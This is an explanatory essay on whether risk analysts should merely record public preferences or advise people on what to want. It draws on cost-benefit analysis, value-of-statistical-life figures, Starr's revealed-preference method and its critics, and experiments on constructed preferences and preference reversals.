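# Should risk analysts advise the public on what to want, or only record its preferences?

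## What does a risk analyst do with the public's preferences?

Risk analysis means assessing how likely and how bad harms are, and advising on how to manage and communicate about them. Risk analysts work for regulators, companies and international bodies on matters such as pesticide residues, reactor safety and road design. The Society for Risk Analysis (2020), the field's leading professional society, defines the field more broadly, to include public policy on risk and the study of how people perceive risks.

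The usual description has three phases. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, or FAO, describes them for food safety. In risk assessment, scientists identify a hazard, work out how harmful it is, estimate how much of it people encounter, and combine the results into a statement of the risk. In risk management, officials weigh the possible policies in the light of that assessment and choose controls. Risk communication runs alongside both, carrying information out to the people affected and bringing their concerns back in. FAO warns that the phases overlap and often happen at the same time. Even so, the line between assessment and management has had official backing for decades: according to the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), it was the subject of the first recommendation in the council's influential 1983 report on how US agencies should handle risk.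 (Whether assessment can really be free of value judgements is a separate dispute.)

Hansson, in *Risk Analysis*, traces the field to the late 1960s, when growing public attention to technological dangers set off a wave of academic work. Much of that work dealt with chemicals and nuclear technology, which had also been targets of public opposition. Renn, in *Risk analysis*, notes that many people date the formal discipline from Chauncey Starr's 1969 article in *Science*, although insurers and transport engineers had been handling particular risks for much longer.

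Renn also describes an early study of a petrochemical facility at Rijnmond in the Netherlands. Between 1979 and 1981, analysts identified 14,000 ways the facility could fail. They grouped these into a manageable number of classes, assigned probabilities to each path to failure, and modelled how toxic material would spread under different weather conditions and whom it would reach. The district council and the companies used the results to negotiate safety requirements. They still had to negotiate because a list of failure scenarios does not determine how much safety is enough.

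### Beliefs and preferences

The analysts at Rijnmond supplied beliefs about what would happen, but the negotiators also needed preferences about what mattered. In *Why preference elicitation is not expert judgement*, French similarly distinguishes science, which deals with what might happen, from values, which deal with how much it matters if it does. He adds that almost every school of risk and decision analysis separates the two.

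The standard formula of decision theory has a slot for each. For every option, list the possible outcomes, multiply the probability of each outcome (p) by its utility (u, a number for how good or bad it is), and add up:

expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

The probabilities represent beliefs and the utilities represent preferences, and ranking the options requires both. Risk analysts often use a simpler version of the formula, in which the size of a risk is the expected number of deaths. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, gives the example of 200 divers who each face a 0.1% chance of dying in an operation, which makes 0.2 expected deaths. This simplification is convenient, but it includes a preference because it treats every expected death as equally bad, however it comes about.

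A case in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) shows how much a decision can depend on people's preferences. Gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just afterwards, or vent the gas, which exposes 10,000 neighbours to a 1-in-1,000 risk of death each. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and venting means 10. Two people can accept all of these figures and still disagree, because one wants the fewest deaths and the other will not send a man to almost certain death to spare each neighbour a small risk. Both need the toxicology to choose sensibly, but more of it will not settle their disagreement.

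### Putting a number on a preference

One of the two main ways economists find out what people want is to infer it from what they do. Preferences inferred this way are called revealed preferences. The classic evidence is the extra pay that workers require for dangerous jobs. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) explains that if $100 is the least a worker will accept for an additional 1-in-100,000 chance of death, he implicitly values the rest of his life at $100 ÷ 0.00001, or $10 million. Purchases of smoke detectors and car safety equipment provide similar evidence. The inference assumes that the worker knows roughly what the risk is, and that the pay he demands for taking on a risk is close to what he would pay to be rid of it.

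A stated preference is one that people report when asked, usually in a survey. Surveys can cover risks that nobody buys or sells, but they rely on answers to hypothetical questions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used both kinds of evidence. Its 1997 report to Congress on the Clean Air Act drew on 26 studies, 21 about wages and risk and five about stated preferences, according to EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*.

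Analysts use both methods to estimate willingness to pay, which is the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or reduce a risk. The value of a statistical life is willingness to pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut.

Take a town of 10,000 people and a water filter that would lower each resident's risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Suppose that each of them would pay up to $1,000 for it. Then

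$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10,000,000.

The calculation for the whole town gives the same figure. If 10,000 people each have their risk reduced by 1 in 10,000, one fewer death is expected, and together they would pay 10,000 × $1,000, or $10 million. The word "statistical" is used because nobody knows whose death the filter would prevent. EPA stresses that the figure is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. It has proposed a plainer unit, dollars per one-in-a-million change in risk. In the town that comes to $10 per person, which carries the same information but sounds much less like the price of a particular person's life.

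The analyst then enters the figure into a cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's total costs and benefits in money. The filter passes if it costs $6 million and fails if it costs $14 million. Passing means only that the people who gain could in principle compensate the people who lose, though nobody is obliged to do so. Partly for that reason, EPA treats the test as only one input to a decision.

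The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of the analysis. A road barrier that costs $12 million for each death it is expected to prevent would pass a cost-benefit test at the department's current figure but not at its 2012 figure.

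### Four roles

The analyst in the example never asked whether $1,000 was a sensible amount for the residents to offer. An analyst who thinks it isn't an analyst's job to ask this holds the recording stance, which is to measure public preferences and treat them as fixed inputs. Such an analyst reports the $1,000, does the division and hands over the result.

Second, the analyst can help the residents clarify what they want. Some of them may not have decided whether the $1,000 was for their own safety or for everyone's. Others may have been thinking of cancer, and would have named a smaller sum for an equal risk of a fatal accident. EPA has raised both complications with its scientific advisers as open measurement problems. An analyst in this role would raise these questions with the residents and accept whatever they decided. The analyst can also do this with groups. The US National Academies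 use the term "broadly based deliberation" for a process in which affected people, policy makers and risk specialists consider the issues together, in a group diverse enough for the important perspectives to be heard.

On the advisory view, analysts should also give reasons about what people ought to want or accept, though people can reject those reasons. An analyst might tell the town that dread of cancer is a poor reason to spend more on preventing a cancer death than another death, or that residents owe something to neighbours downstream whom the survey left out.

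Finally, an analyst could decide for them whether to install the filter, based on the analyst's own view of what is good for them. Few people defend this as a general practice. French says it is undemocratic and paternalistic to take society's preferences from experts at all.

Medicine has long had a version of this argument. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) distinguishes four ideal types of physician that closely match the four roles. The informative physician supplies facts and carries out the patient's choice. The interpretive physician helps the patient work out values that may be half-formed or in conflict. The deliberative physician argues for the health-related values that seem most worthy, but does not go beyond persuasion. The paternalistic physician promotes the patient's well-being whatever the patient currently prefers.

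Their main example is a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer that has not spread to the lymph nodes. She has recently divorced and gone back to work. Evidence at the time did not show that any form of surgery gave better survival than the others, and it was unclear whether chemotherapy would help her. The four physicians have the same evidence but respond differently. The informative physician explains the evidence, mentions the clinical trials open to her, and recommends nothing. The paternalistic physician arranges radiation and urges chemotherapy, arguing that a few months of hardship are worth the possible extra years. The interpretive physician listens, concludes that she wants to fight the cancer without losing her self-image or her time, and suggests radiation without chemotherapy. The deliberative physician proposes radiation and a clinical trial of chemotherapy, partly because she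 would be helping women who fall ill later.

Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model, and their central argument is about autonomy. The informative model presupposes that patients have known and fixed values, but people are often unsure what they want and can revise their desires on reflection. On this account, a patient who never examines her preferences is not fully autonomous, even if she gets everything she asks for. They admit that doctors have no privileged knowledge of how health ranks against other goods, and that persuasion can become paternalistic. The interpretive model has a similar weakness, since hurried doctors may present their own values as the patient's.

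These ideas apply to risk analysis only by analogy. Emanuel and Emanuel suggest that their preferred model also suits lawyers, clergy and teachers, but they do not mention risk analysts, and the differences are large. A doctor advises one patient at a time, while a risk analyst serves a population whose members want incompatible things and will all be bound by the resulting rule. Emanuel and Emanuel also defend their model by noting that patients choose doctors partly for their values. Patients can leave a doctor whose values they dislike, but hardly anyone chooses a regulator's economist.

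The deliberative model also takes a great deal of time, and Emanuel and Emanuel concede that the informative model may be right where doctor and patient meet only once, as in a walk-in clinic. A survey on water filters is more like a walk-in visit than years with a family doctor. The four models describe the roles well, but extending Emanuel and Emanuel's preference for the deliberative model to risk analysts would require further argument.

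### Advice about facts, consistency and ends

Even people who think analysts should only record preferences rarely object to some kinds of advice, such as correcting factual mistakes. If the residents offered $1,000 because they believed that the filter would remove a 1-in-100 risk, the analyst should tell them that the real figure is 1 in 10,000.

Advice about consistency concerns how a person's preferences fit together. Suppose a resident would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk from the water but only $50 to remove an equal risk from the road outside. The analyst can point out the mismatch without saying which amount is wrong, and the resident may change one of them or explain the difference. An informed preference is what a person would want with accurate information and sound reasoning. Someone can believe that analysts should only record preferences and still think they should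 record informed preferences rather than first answers.

But this kind of advice is less neutral than it looks, because an analyst can introduce a value while claiming to check the logic. Hansson thinks that what he calls the received view of decision theory is badly misleading. On that view, the theory adds no values of its own and only works out, from how much people value each outcome when it is certain, how they should value every gamble among those outcomes. A 1-in-1,000 chance that 1,000 people die and a 1-in-10 chance that ten people die each come to one expected death, so an analyst might tell the public that it is inconsistent to fear one more than the other. But that follows only if the expected number of deaths is all that matters, and a person who thinks a single catastrophe is worse than scattered losses has not contradicted herself. Hansson does accept that some combinations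 of preferences are unacceptable.

Someone who advises people on what to want is open about the values behind the advice. Emanuel and Emanuel observe that doctors give such advice constantly. Doctors press patients to stop smoking and to exercise because they think patients should value their health more. They urge patients with HIV to practise safer sex for the good of other people.

The same piece of advice can be of any of these kinds, and we can tell which by asking what reply would defeat it. Suppose a doctor tells a smoker to quit. If the smoker has underestimated the danger, the doctor can correct the figure. If she wants above all to see her grandchildren grow up, the doctor can point out that smoking conflicts with that goal. But she may answer that she knows the odds, has thought about the years she might lose, and would still rather smoke. A doctor who keeps arguing after that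 is giving advice about ends, and the dispute between the recording and advisory stances is mainly about whether risk analysts should give such advice.

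## Why should analysts take preferences as given?

An analyst who takes people's preferences as given still has to find out what they are. Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to do this without asking anyone. In his 1969 article in *Science*, he assumed that the death toll a society tolerates from a technology reflects a rough trade-off between the technology's dangers and its benefits. If that is right, analysts can infer the public's preferences from accident records and use them to judge new technologies such as nuclear power.

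### What accident records reveal

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, set out Starr's method and then repeated it on his own data. Starr made two assumptions: that national accident records are good enough to show consistent patterns in deaths from technology, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to support predictions. He started with miners and found that their accident rates rose with roughly the third power of their wages. He then estimated the risks and benefits of several other activities, sorted them into voluntary and involuntary ones, and saw the same relationship again. In symbols,

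acceptable risk ∝ benefit³,

so a technology with twice the benefit could impose 2³, or eight, times the risk. The voluntary and involuntary activities lay on separate curves about a factor of 1,000 apart. Starr inferred that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that people use the risk of death from disease as a yardstick, because the risk of car travel had settled slightly below it as driving became almost universal.

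Starr's numbers did not hold up when Otway and Cohen repeated his analysis. A miner's wage pays mostly for his labour, and wage-setting manuals of the time attributed at most a tenth of industrial pay to danger. Once Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary work, risk rose roughly linearly with the remaining pay. Larger coal mines also tended to have higher pay and lower accident rates than small ones, the reverse of what Starr's rule predicts.

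The factor of 1,000 had even less support. Starr's involuntary curve had four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. (Counting a plane trip as involuntary is itself a judgement call.) He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he could have put that point anywhere along the benefit axis. Otway and Cohen left it out and found that risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit on the involuntary curve. Their exponent for voluntary activities was 1.8. Doubling the benefit would then multiply the acceptable risk by about 64 for involuntary activities and about 3.5 for voluntary ones. The curves cross, so no single ratio holds between them. Otway and Cohen do not defend their own exponents either, because with so few points, moving one changes the results greatly. A different estimate of benefit could easily move a point. Starr valued electricity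 at about $1,000 per person a year, while another method gave Otway and Cohen $100 at most.

Otway and Cohen still thought that control over a risk, and the chance to avoid it, matter to people. They also noted that Starr had hedged his findings much more carefully than many who cited him.

Even with better data, a more basic difficulty would have remained, because people can live with a risk without finding it acceptable. They may not know how large it is, or they may have no alternative. Rising incomes can also explain the growth of driving without any collective judgement about safety. Over a period in which car use grew about sevenfold, disposable income grew about fourfold, and more people could afford a car.

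In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, directly about 30 activities and technologies. The respondents rated the risk and benefit of each and said what level of risk would be acceptable. If existing risks already reflected a social bargain, respondents should have seen higher risks where they saw higher benefits, and been fairly content with both. Instead, they saw little systematic relationship between risk and benefit, and thought most current risks were too high. However, the levels of risk they called acceptable did rise with benefit. So Starr seems to have been right that people will accept more risk for more benefit, but wrong to assume that existing risks already reflected the trade-off they wanted.

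Voluntariness was also only one of the characteristics that mattered. The respondents rated each activity on nine characteristics. Statistical analysis reduced these to two dimensions, which predicted how much risk respondents would accept for a given benefit. In related work on the same 30 activities, *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found that lay people's judgements of risk correlated with their dread of a hazard and the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal.

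The study surveyed only 76 members of one civic group rather than a sample of the American public, and survey answers can shift with the wording of the question, but it is still hard to dismiss as a test of Starr's premise. An analyst who wanted only to record preferences would have told the government in 1969, based on people's behaviour, that existing risks were about right, and in 1978, based on survey answers, that most were too high. To choose between behaviour and answers, the analyst must judge which better represents what people want, and neither dataset provides that judgement.

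### Four arguments for recording

Whichever method analysts use, they need a reason to think that the public's preferences should settle the matter at all. People who hold the recording stance have at least four. The most familiar among economists is about welfare:

1. Policy on risk should make people better off.
2. Each person is the best judge of what makes her better off.
3. So policy should follow people's own preferences, and analysts should measure them.

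Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, calls the second premise, that people are the best judges of their own welfare, a fundamental notion of the welfare economics behind cost-benefit analysis. It constrains analysts more than some of them like. The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi wanted governments to save as many lives as possible per dollar, and saw other preferences as signs of the limits of human rationality. Linnerooth-Buyer notes that cost-benefit analysis supports their rule only if people care mainly about their odds of survival. If residents would pay extra to avoid a disaster that could kill a thousand of them at once, an economist who accepts the premise has to count that extra amount.

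The premise requires only that people judge their own welfare better than the analyst does, even if they sometimes make mistakes. This is plausible when they are choosing bread, but much less so when they are judging a chemical nobody has heard of. The premise also doesn't cover a resident's view of what her town owes to people downstream, because that view isn't a report on her own welfare and she has no special authority about theirs.

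A second argument would hold even if people judged their own welfare badly:

1. Adults are entitled to set their own aims.
2. An analyst who replaces their aims with better ones treats them as unfit to do so.
3. So analysts should work from people's actual aims, including foolish ones.

This is a good argument against an analyst who installs the filter because he thinks he knows best, but it is much weaker against one who tries to persuade people. A doctor who tells a smoker that her health should matter more to her, and then accepts her answer, has left the decision with her, and arguing with people can be a way of taking their aims seriously.

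The remaining arguments concern public authority. One is about the policy:

1. Rules about risk bind people who disagree about what matters.
2. Such rules are legitimate only if their authority comes from the people they bind.
3. So the rules should rest on the public's preferences, and no expert's moral theory can replace them.

The other is about the adviser:

1. Training in toxicology or statistics gives analysts no special competence about ends.
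2. The public cannot vote analysts out.
3. People who have neither competence nor a mandate should not steer public decisions about ends.
4. So analysts should leave ends to the public.

The premises of the argument from legitimacy do not establish its conclusion. Elections, legislatures and public hearings also draw their authority from the people bound by the result. It is not obvious that a survey of willingness to pay does so better than they do, or at all, since nobody who answered it consented to be governed by the average answer.

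Of the four arguments, the one about the adviser is the most awkward for someone who wants analysts to give advice about ends. When the same office gives moral advice and produces the official estimate of how many people the reactor will kill, readers who can't check the estimate may give the advice undeserved weight. This weakens the obvious reply that advice isn't power, and that nobody thinks a newspaper columnist should keep quiet just because she has no mandate or certified competence about ends. The columnist doesn't produce the official estimate. The risk of undeserved weight is a reason for analysts to keep their estimates and their advice visibly apart. It supports a complete ban on advice only if the two can't be kept apart, or if readers will defer anyway.

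### Value or legitimacy?

Economists sometimes implicitly rely on a more sweeping defence, that nothing has value apart from what people prefer. *Preferences in their Place* (Lenman, 2000) separates this claim from the political claim that policy should respond to citizens' preferences. The claim about value belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral talk means and whether there are moral facts. Someone can accept the political claim on democratic grounds while believing that the public is often wrong about what is valuable.

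Lenman thinks the metaethical defence is irrelevant, though he shares much of the outlook behind it. He too doubts that values are facts out in the world. He prefers expressivism, the view that calling something good expresses an attitude towards it. On this view a value judgement expresses a preference but is not *about* the preference, much as "snow is white" expresses a belief but is about snow. In Lenman's example, Vito says that motherhood is good and Michael says that it isn't. They plainly disagree, but if each man were only reporting his own preferences, both reports could be true and there would be no disagreement.

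Someone can therefore think that value judgements come from human attitudes and still deny that wanting a thing makes it valuable. Lenman says that if he wanted to exterminate people of other races, his desire would not make doing so all right. People also don't usually consult their preferences when they deliberate. Vito sends his mother chocolates because they will please her, and he hardly considers that sending them would also satisfy a desire of his. By the time he has a complete ranking of his options for an economist to measure, he has finished the difficult thinking.

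Some philosophers, such as David Gauthier, identify value with a measure of preference. On that view, metaethics would matter to whether analysts should take preferences as given. Otherwise it seems to settle very little, because people can want governments to count preferences, or to do something else, whether or not they believe in objective moral facts.

The political defence is that citizens disagree deeply about morality, so perhaps the state should stay neutral between their moral views, as it does between their religions. It could then base its decisions only on preferences, and would satisfy as many of them as it could. Lenman replies that maximising the satisfaction of preferences is itself a contested moral doctrine, so a state that adopts it is not neutral. He adds that John Rawls, the best-known philosophical defender of neutrality, allowed public argument to draw on widely shared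 values such as equality. Concern for nature may be another such value, since politicians of nearly every party feel they must at least profess it.

Lenman still sees a modest role for cost-benefit analysis, an idea he takes partly from the philosopher Donald Hubin. Nearly every moral outlook gives some weight to people's welfare, so nearly everyone has reason to want the information the analysis provides. Hubin compares the method to majority voting. No sensible person thinks that a majority makes a policy right, but voting is a fair way to settle some questions and a terrible way to settle others, and people have to argue about which are which. Cost-benefit analysis can't settle where it should be used. Hubin suspects that it might fail its own test, because people might pay to live in a society that decides certain issues by other means.

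Lenman writes about environmental valuation and does not discuss what analysts may say. If applied to analysts, his position supports recording preferences carefully as evidence for a democratic body, but gives no reason to treat the total of those preferences as the answer. It also allows an analyst to offer reasons about ends, as one participant among many, as long as someone else decides.

### Income and citizenship

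The usual measure of preference is willingness to pay, which depends partly on how much money people have. Suppose a second town, poorer but the same size as the first, considered the same water filter, and its residents would pay only $200 each instead of $1,000. The implied value of a statistical life would fall from $10 million to $2 million. By this measure, a $6 million filter would be worth its cost in the richer town but not in the poorer one, even though it would work equally well in both.

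Linnerooth-Buyer reports the standard reply that society's resources are finite, so it must ration safety somehow. She finds this convincing in the aggregate but doubtful in individual cases. A more practical answer is that agencies can use the same value of a statistical life for everybody, as the US Department of Transportation does. At $14.2 million, both filters pass.

The single figure helps the poorer town if someone else pays. If its own residents have to pay, each gives up $600 for something she values at $200. An analyst who applies the single figure there is no longer recording the residents' preferences. He is overriding them for the sake of equality, which may be the right thing to do.

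The answer also depends on how the analyst asks the question. An analyst can ask what residents would pay for clean water or how much compensation they would need to go without it. Linnerooth-Buyer observes that the gap between the two answers is likely to grow with the danger. No sum would persuade most people to accept certain and immediate death, but they could pay only a finite sum to avoid it. To choose between the questions, the analyst must assume either that residents have to buy safe water or that it is already theirs, and cannot determine which is right from their preferences.

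Mark Sagoff, a philosopher and one of the best-known critics of cost-benefit analysis in environmental policy, raises a different problem. He argues that people judge differently as citizens and as consumers. A woman might buy the cheapest strawberries in the shop and vote to ban the pesticide used on them. This need not be hypocritical. In the shop she is deciding how to spend her own money, and her one purchase will not affect whether farms use the pesticide, whereas in voting she is deciding what rule everyone should live under. If analysts infer her preferences from her shopping, they will record what she wants as a consumer and miss her judgment as a citizen.

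A defender of recording can fairly reply that analysts should also record people's views as citizens, by asking which policies they support. So Sagoff's distinction does not justify analysts in substituting their own values for the public's. Public debate does not remove the need to combine conflicting views, either. Lenman cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that deliberation rarely ends in unanimity.

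Analysts run into trouble when they convert the citizen's view into money. Suppose the woman would pay $50 towards a ban because she thinks the pesticide wrongs farm workers, and a richer neighbour would pay $500 to prevent one because he thinks bans wrong farmers. Each is making a judgement supported by reasons, and adding up the dollars wrongly treats his reasons as ten times better than hers. Analysts could count people instead, but then they would be holding an unofficial referendum rather than measuring demand.

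### Adding people up

Even if analysts knew exactly what each person wants, they would still need a way to combine those preferences. Shrader-Frechette (2005), in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, illustrates the usual method with a university that might double its parking fee to $400 a year and build a garage. Susan has a job off campus and hates walking through mud to her car, so she would be $100 better off even after paying the higher fee. Sally lives two hours away and is studying on her savings, and she would be $200 worse off. The analyst adds up these gains and losses for everyone affected. Economists use the same method for dams and reactors, and some now use it for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

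Suppose there are three students like Susan and one like Sally. The three gain $300 in total and the fourth loses $200, so the garage passes with a net gain of $100. Three students want a garage and one wants the muddy car park she already has, but none of them has a preference for a total of $100. The analyst supplies the rule that the gains of three outweigh the loss of the fourth.

In *Economic (ir)rationality in risk analysis*, Hansson (2006) criticizes his fellow risk analysts for adding up risks and benefits across different people and using the totals to support the view that a person should accept a risk if it brings larger benefits to others. Modern welfare economics in the tradition of Vilfredo Pareto avoids such comparisons between people and doesn't require anyone to accept a disadvantage for someone else's greater gain. So analysts can't cite that tradition when they call a neighbourhood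 irrational for refusing a risky plant. Whether the residents ought to make that sacrifice for others is a moral question.

The most effective reply is that Pareto's standard is nearly useless for government. It counts a change as an improvement only if somebody gains and nobody loses, and almost every public decision hurts someone. Cost-benefit analysts therefore ask only whether the winners *could* compensate the losers, a test named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. If a government applies that test to thousands of projects, people who lose from one should gain from others, and nearly everyone may come out ahead. On this account, the public would have reason to choose the rule in advance, and the analyst would merely apply it.

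That reply depends on the losses being spread around, and they may well not be. Shrader-Frechette notes the complaint that poor people often have to live where pollution is worst, and people who live beside an incinerator are likely to get a motorway too. The reply also works better for financial losses than for deaths, since nobody can compensate a resident whom a plant has killed. Governments can partly answer these objections by actually paying people to accept a risk, but then they need the residents' agreement, and the total of gains and losses no longer settles the decision by itself.

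The most general objection, from the environmental philosopher Bryan Norton, is that treating preferences as the final authority is itself an ethical choice. If a man would pay $1,000 to have a waste site moved into a neighbourhood whose residents he despises, an analyst who enters the $1,000 as a benefit has decided that spite counts as much as fear for one's children.

Defenders of taking preferences as given can admit this and keep their position. An election official who counts every ballot without asking about motives has also made an ethical commitment, to equal votes, but she has not taken a party's side, because choosing who decides is different from choosing what they should decide. The comparison is good, although the official, unlike the analyst, has a rule set by law and voters with one ballot each. Analysts who admit to an ethical commitment can no longer say that they record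 preferences because science is neutral and advice about ends is not. They have to rely on ethical arguments, like the four above, and defend them as such.

### A tool with adjustable weights

Shrader-Frechette accepts many of these criticisms and denies that they are reasons to give up the method. She calls it risk-cost-benefit analysis, and in her view it is a formal calculus that people with quite different ethical views can use. Critics who call it inherently utilitarian, she argues, are confusing the method with the people who first used it. She grants that it always ranks options by their consequences. But analysts can weight those consequences:

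weighted total = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

where b is the net benefit to each group in dollars and w is the weight the analyst gives that group. Suppose an incinerator would bring a rich district $5 million and cost a poor one $3 million. With equal weights the total is $2 million, and the project passes. If a dollar counts double in the poor district, the total is $5 million − $6 million, or −$1 million, and it fails.

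Analysts can account for other ethical views in the same way. They can give more weight to a risk that falls unfairly on some people than to one that everybody shares. Someone who believes that future generations have the same rights as people alive now can set the discount rate to zero, so that future costs and benefits count as much as present ones. Shrader-Frechette reports a suggestion from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney that analysts assign a value of minus infinity to any violation of a right that nobody may trade away, such as a right not to be given cancer.

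The last device stops the calculus from ranking most options. Minus infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still minus infinity, and almost every option, including doing nothing, carries some small chance of giving somebody cancer, so they all score the same. Shrader-Frechette makes a better suggestion elsewhere in the essay, which is to remove options that violate rights before the calculation starts, just as analysts already remove technically impossible ones. This would rule out a preservative that would kill people with diabetes. But somebody still has to say how small a risk must be before it stops violating a right, and the calculus can't supply that number either.

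She also argues that reasonable people reject a method only when they have a better one. This argument is popular. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, traces the phrase in his title to the legal scholar Barbara Fried and finds much the same confidence in Cass Sunstein, who holds that data-driven regulation is impossible without assessing both costs and benefits. The argument is persuasive as a case for keeping accounts, since governments that refuse to add up what their policies cost still incur the costs. It is a much weaker case for letting willingness to pay decide, because there are other ways to keep accounts. Lenman mentions listing environmental harms in physical units without pricing them. Officials would then have to do more of the weighing themselves, where everyone could see it.

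If the method can work with any set of ethical weights, using it is no reason for analysts to only record preferences. Once an analyst gives a poor household's dollar double weight, her total no longer measures what people would pay. She could ask the public for the weights, but she would still have to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Shrader-Frechette proposes that groups with different ethical assumptions each analyze the same project separately, and she reports that Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, have done this successfully. This approach suits a town choosing between two sites for an incinerator, where each side can hire an economist and officials can see which assumptions produce which result. People who live downwind and can't afford an economist would need someone else to pay for one.

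## Do people have preferences about unfamiliar risks to record?

All four arguments for recording preferences assume that people have preferences to record. Suppose a surveyor asks a resident what she would pay for a water filter that lowers her risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. If she has never thought about a risk that small, she will probably come up with an amount on the spot, and the analyst won't be able to tell from the recorded figures that her answer had less thought behind it than that of a neighbour who has worried about the water for years.

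The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein wrote in *Knowing What You Want* (1988, first published in 1980) that researchers who study values take it on faith that people have reasonably well-defined opinions and that careful questions bring these out without changing them. But when people don't know what they want, the questions can shape the answers. A confusing question adds random error, and one that hints at a "correct" response pushes everybody's answers in the same direction. Asking for an exact figure can make a vague feeling look like a firm view.

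A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, so it depends partly on how the analyst asks. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) argues that people cannot avoid forming preferences this way, because nobody can know what she wants in every possible situation. ("Labile" means easily changed.) People work out what they want in a particular case from more basic values, and they look for cues, which can come from a helpful interviewer or from an advertiser.

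On this account, the resident does have values. She cares about her life, her children and her savings. But the surveyor wants to know the rate at which she would trade one of these for another, and she may not have such a rate.

### From articulated to basic values

In *Value Elicitation* (1991), Fischhoff described a range of views about how fully people have formed their preferences before an interview. At one end, people have articulated values and already hold an answer to whatever the analyst asks. At the other, they have only basic values and must derive an answer from them. In between, they have stable views about parts of a problem and need help putting the parts together.

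The same person can be at different points on this range for different topics. She is more likely to have articulated values about things she knows well, has lived with and has heard other people argue about. Articulated values are also more likely when the consequences are few, fairly certain and similar in kind. Bread meets nearly all of these conditions, and a newly invented pesticide meets almost none.

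An analyst who treats a vague value as a firm one will report a precise figure, even though a differently worded survey would have produced a different one. If she instead mistakes a firm value for a vague one and starts coaching, she may talk somebody out of a view that he had good reasons for.

Fischhoff's chapter in the *Handbook of Environmental Economics* divides valuation into four tasks: specifying the question, understanding its terms, working out a value for that question from more general values, and expressing it in a form others can use. A respondent who cares a great deal about something can therefore still give a meaningless number if she fails at the last task.

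Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1992) describes a study in which people seem to have had a stable ranking of risks but taken their dollar values from the question. The researchers asked people to judge how serious a loss to society one death was, for 34 causes ranging from smoking to nuclear accidents. Respondents compared each death with a standard loss and said how many times worse or better it was. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. If people had dollar values in mind, the second group's multipliers should have been 100 times larger, but the two sets were almost the same. The average rating for a death from alcohol was 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second, which implies a loss of $910,000 in one and $8,900 in the other. Yet the groups agreed closely about which deaths were worse, with a correlation of 0.94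 across the 34 causes.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

If people already have preferences, equivalent ways of asking about them should produce the same ranking, just as weighing two stones on a pan balance or a sliding scale should show the same one to be heavier. Psychologists call this assumption procedure invariance. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews more than two decades of experiments that contradict it.

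He and Lichtenstein ran one of them on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents each. A typical pair of bets consisted of:

- a safer bet, with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24;
- a long shot, with a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

The bets have the same expected value:

safer bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9 chips

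long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9 chips.

Each gambler first chose between the bets and later gave the lowest price at which he would sell each one. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but they put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot, which is called a preference reversal.

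Inconsistent preferences can cost people money. Suppose a gambler prefers a safer bet to a long shot, but values the safer bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 12, and will buy or sell at those prices. If he starts with the long shot, he will swap it with an experimenter for the safer bet, sell the safer bet for 8 chips, and buy back the long shot for 12. He then holds the bet he started with and is 4 chips poorer, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Slovic reports that some people stuck to their answers through trades like these.

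In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the evidence for preference reversals. Their experiment addressed 13 possible objections, including that participants might behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Other economists still found them after raising the stakes or putting the cash on a desk in front of participants.

Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later traced most reversals to the pricing. In nearly two-thirds of cases, people preferred the price they had named for the long shot to the bet itself. A likely reason is that asking people for an amount of money draws their attention to the amounts in the bet. When Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky replaced cash prizes with things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%.

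Preferences about safety show a similar discrepancy. In an experiment by Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic, one road-safety programme would cost $55 million a year and leave 500 casualties, while another would cost $12 million and leave 570. When people chose between the two, 67% took the programme with fewer casualties. Other groups saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the safer programme.

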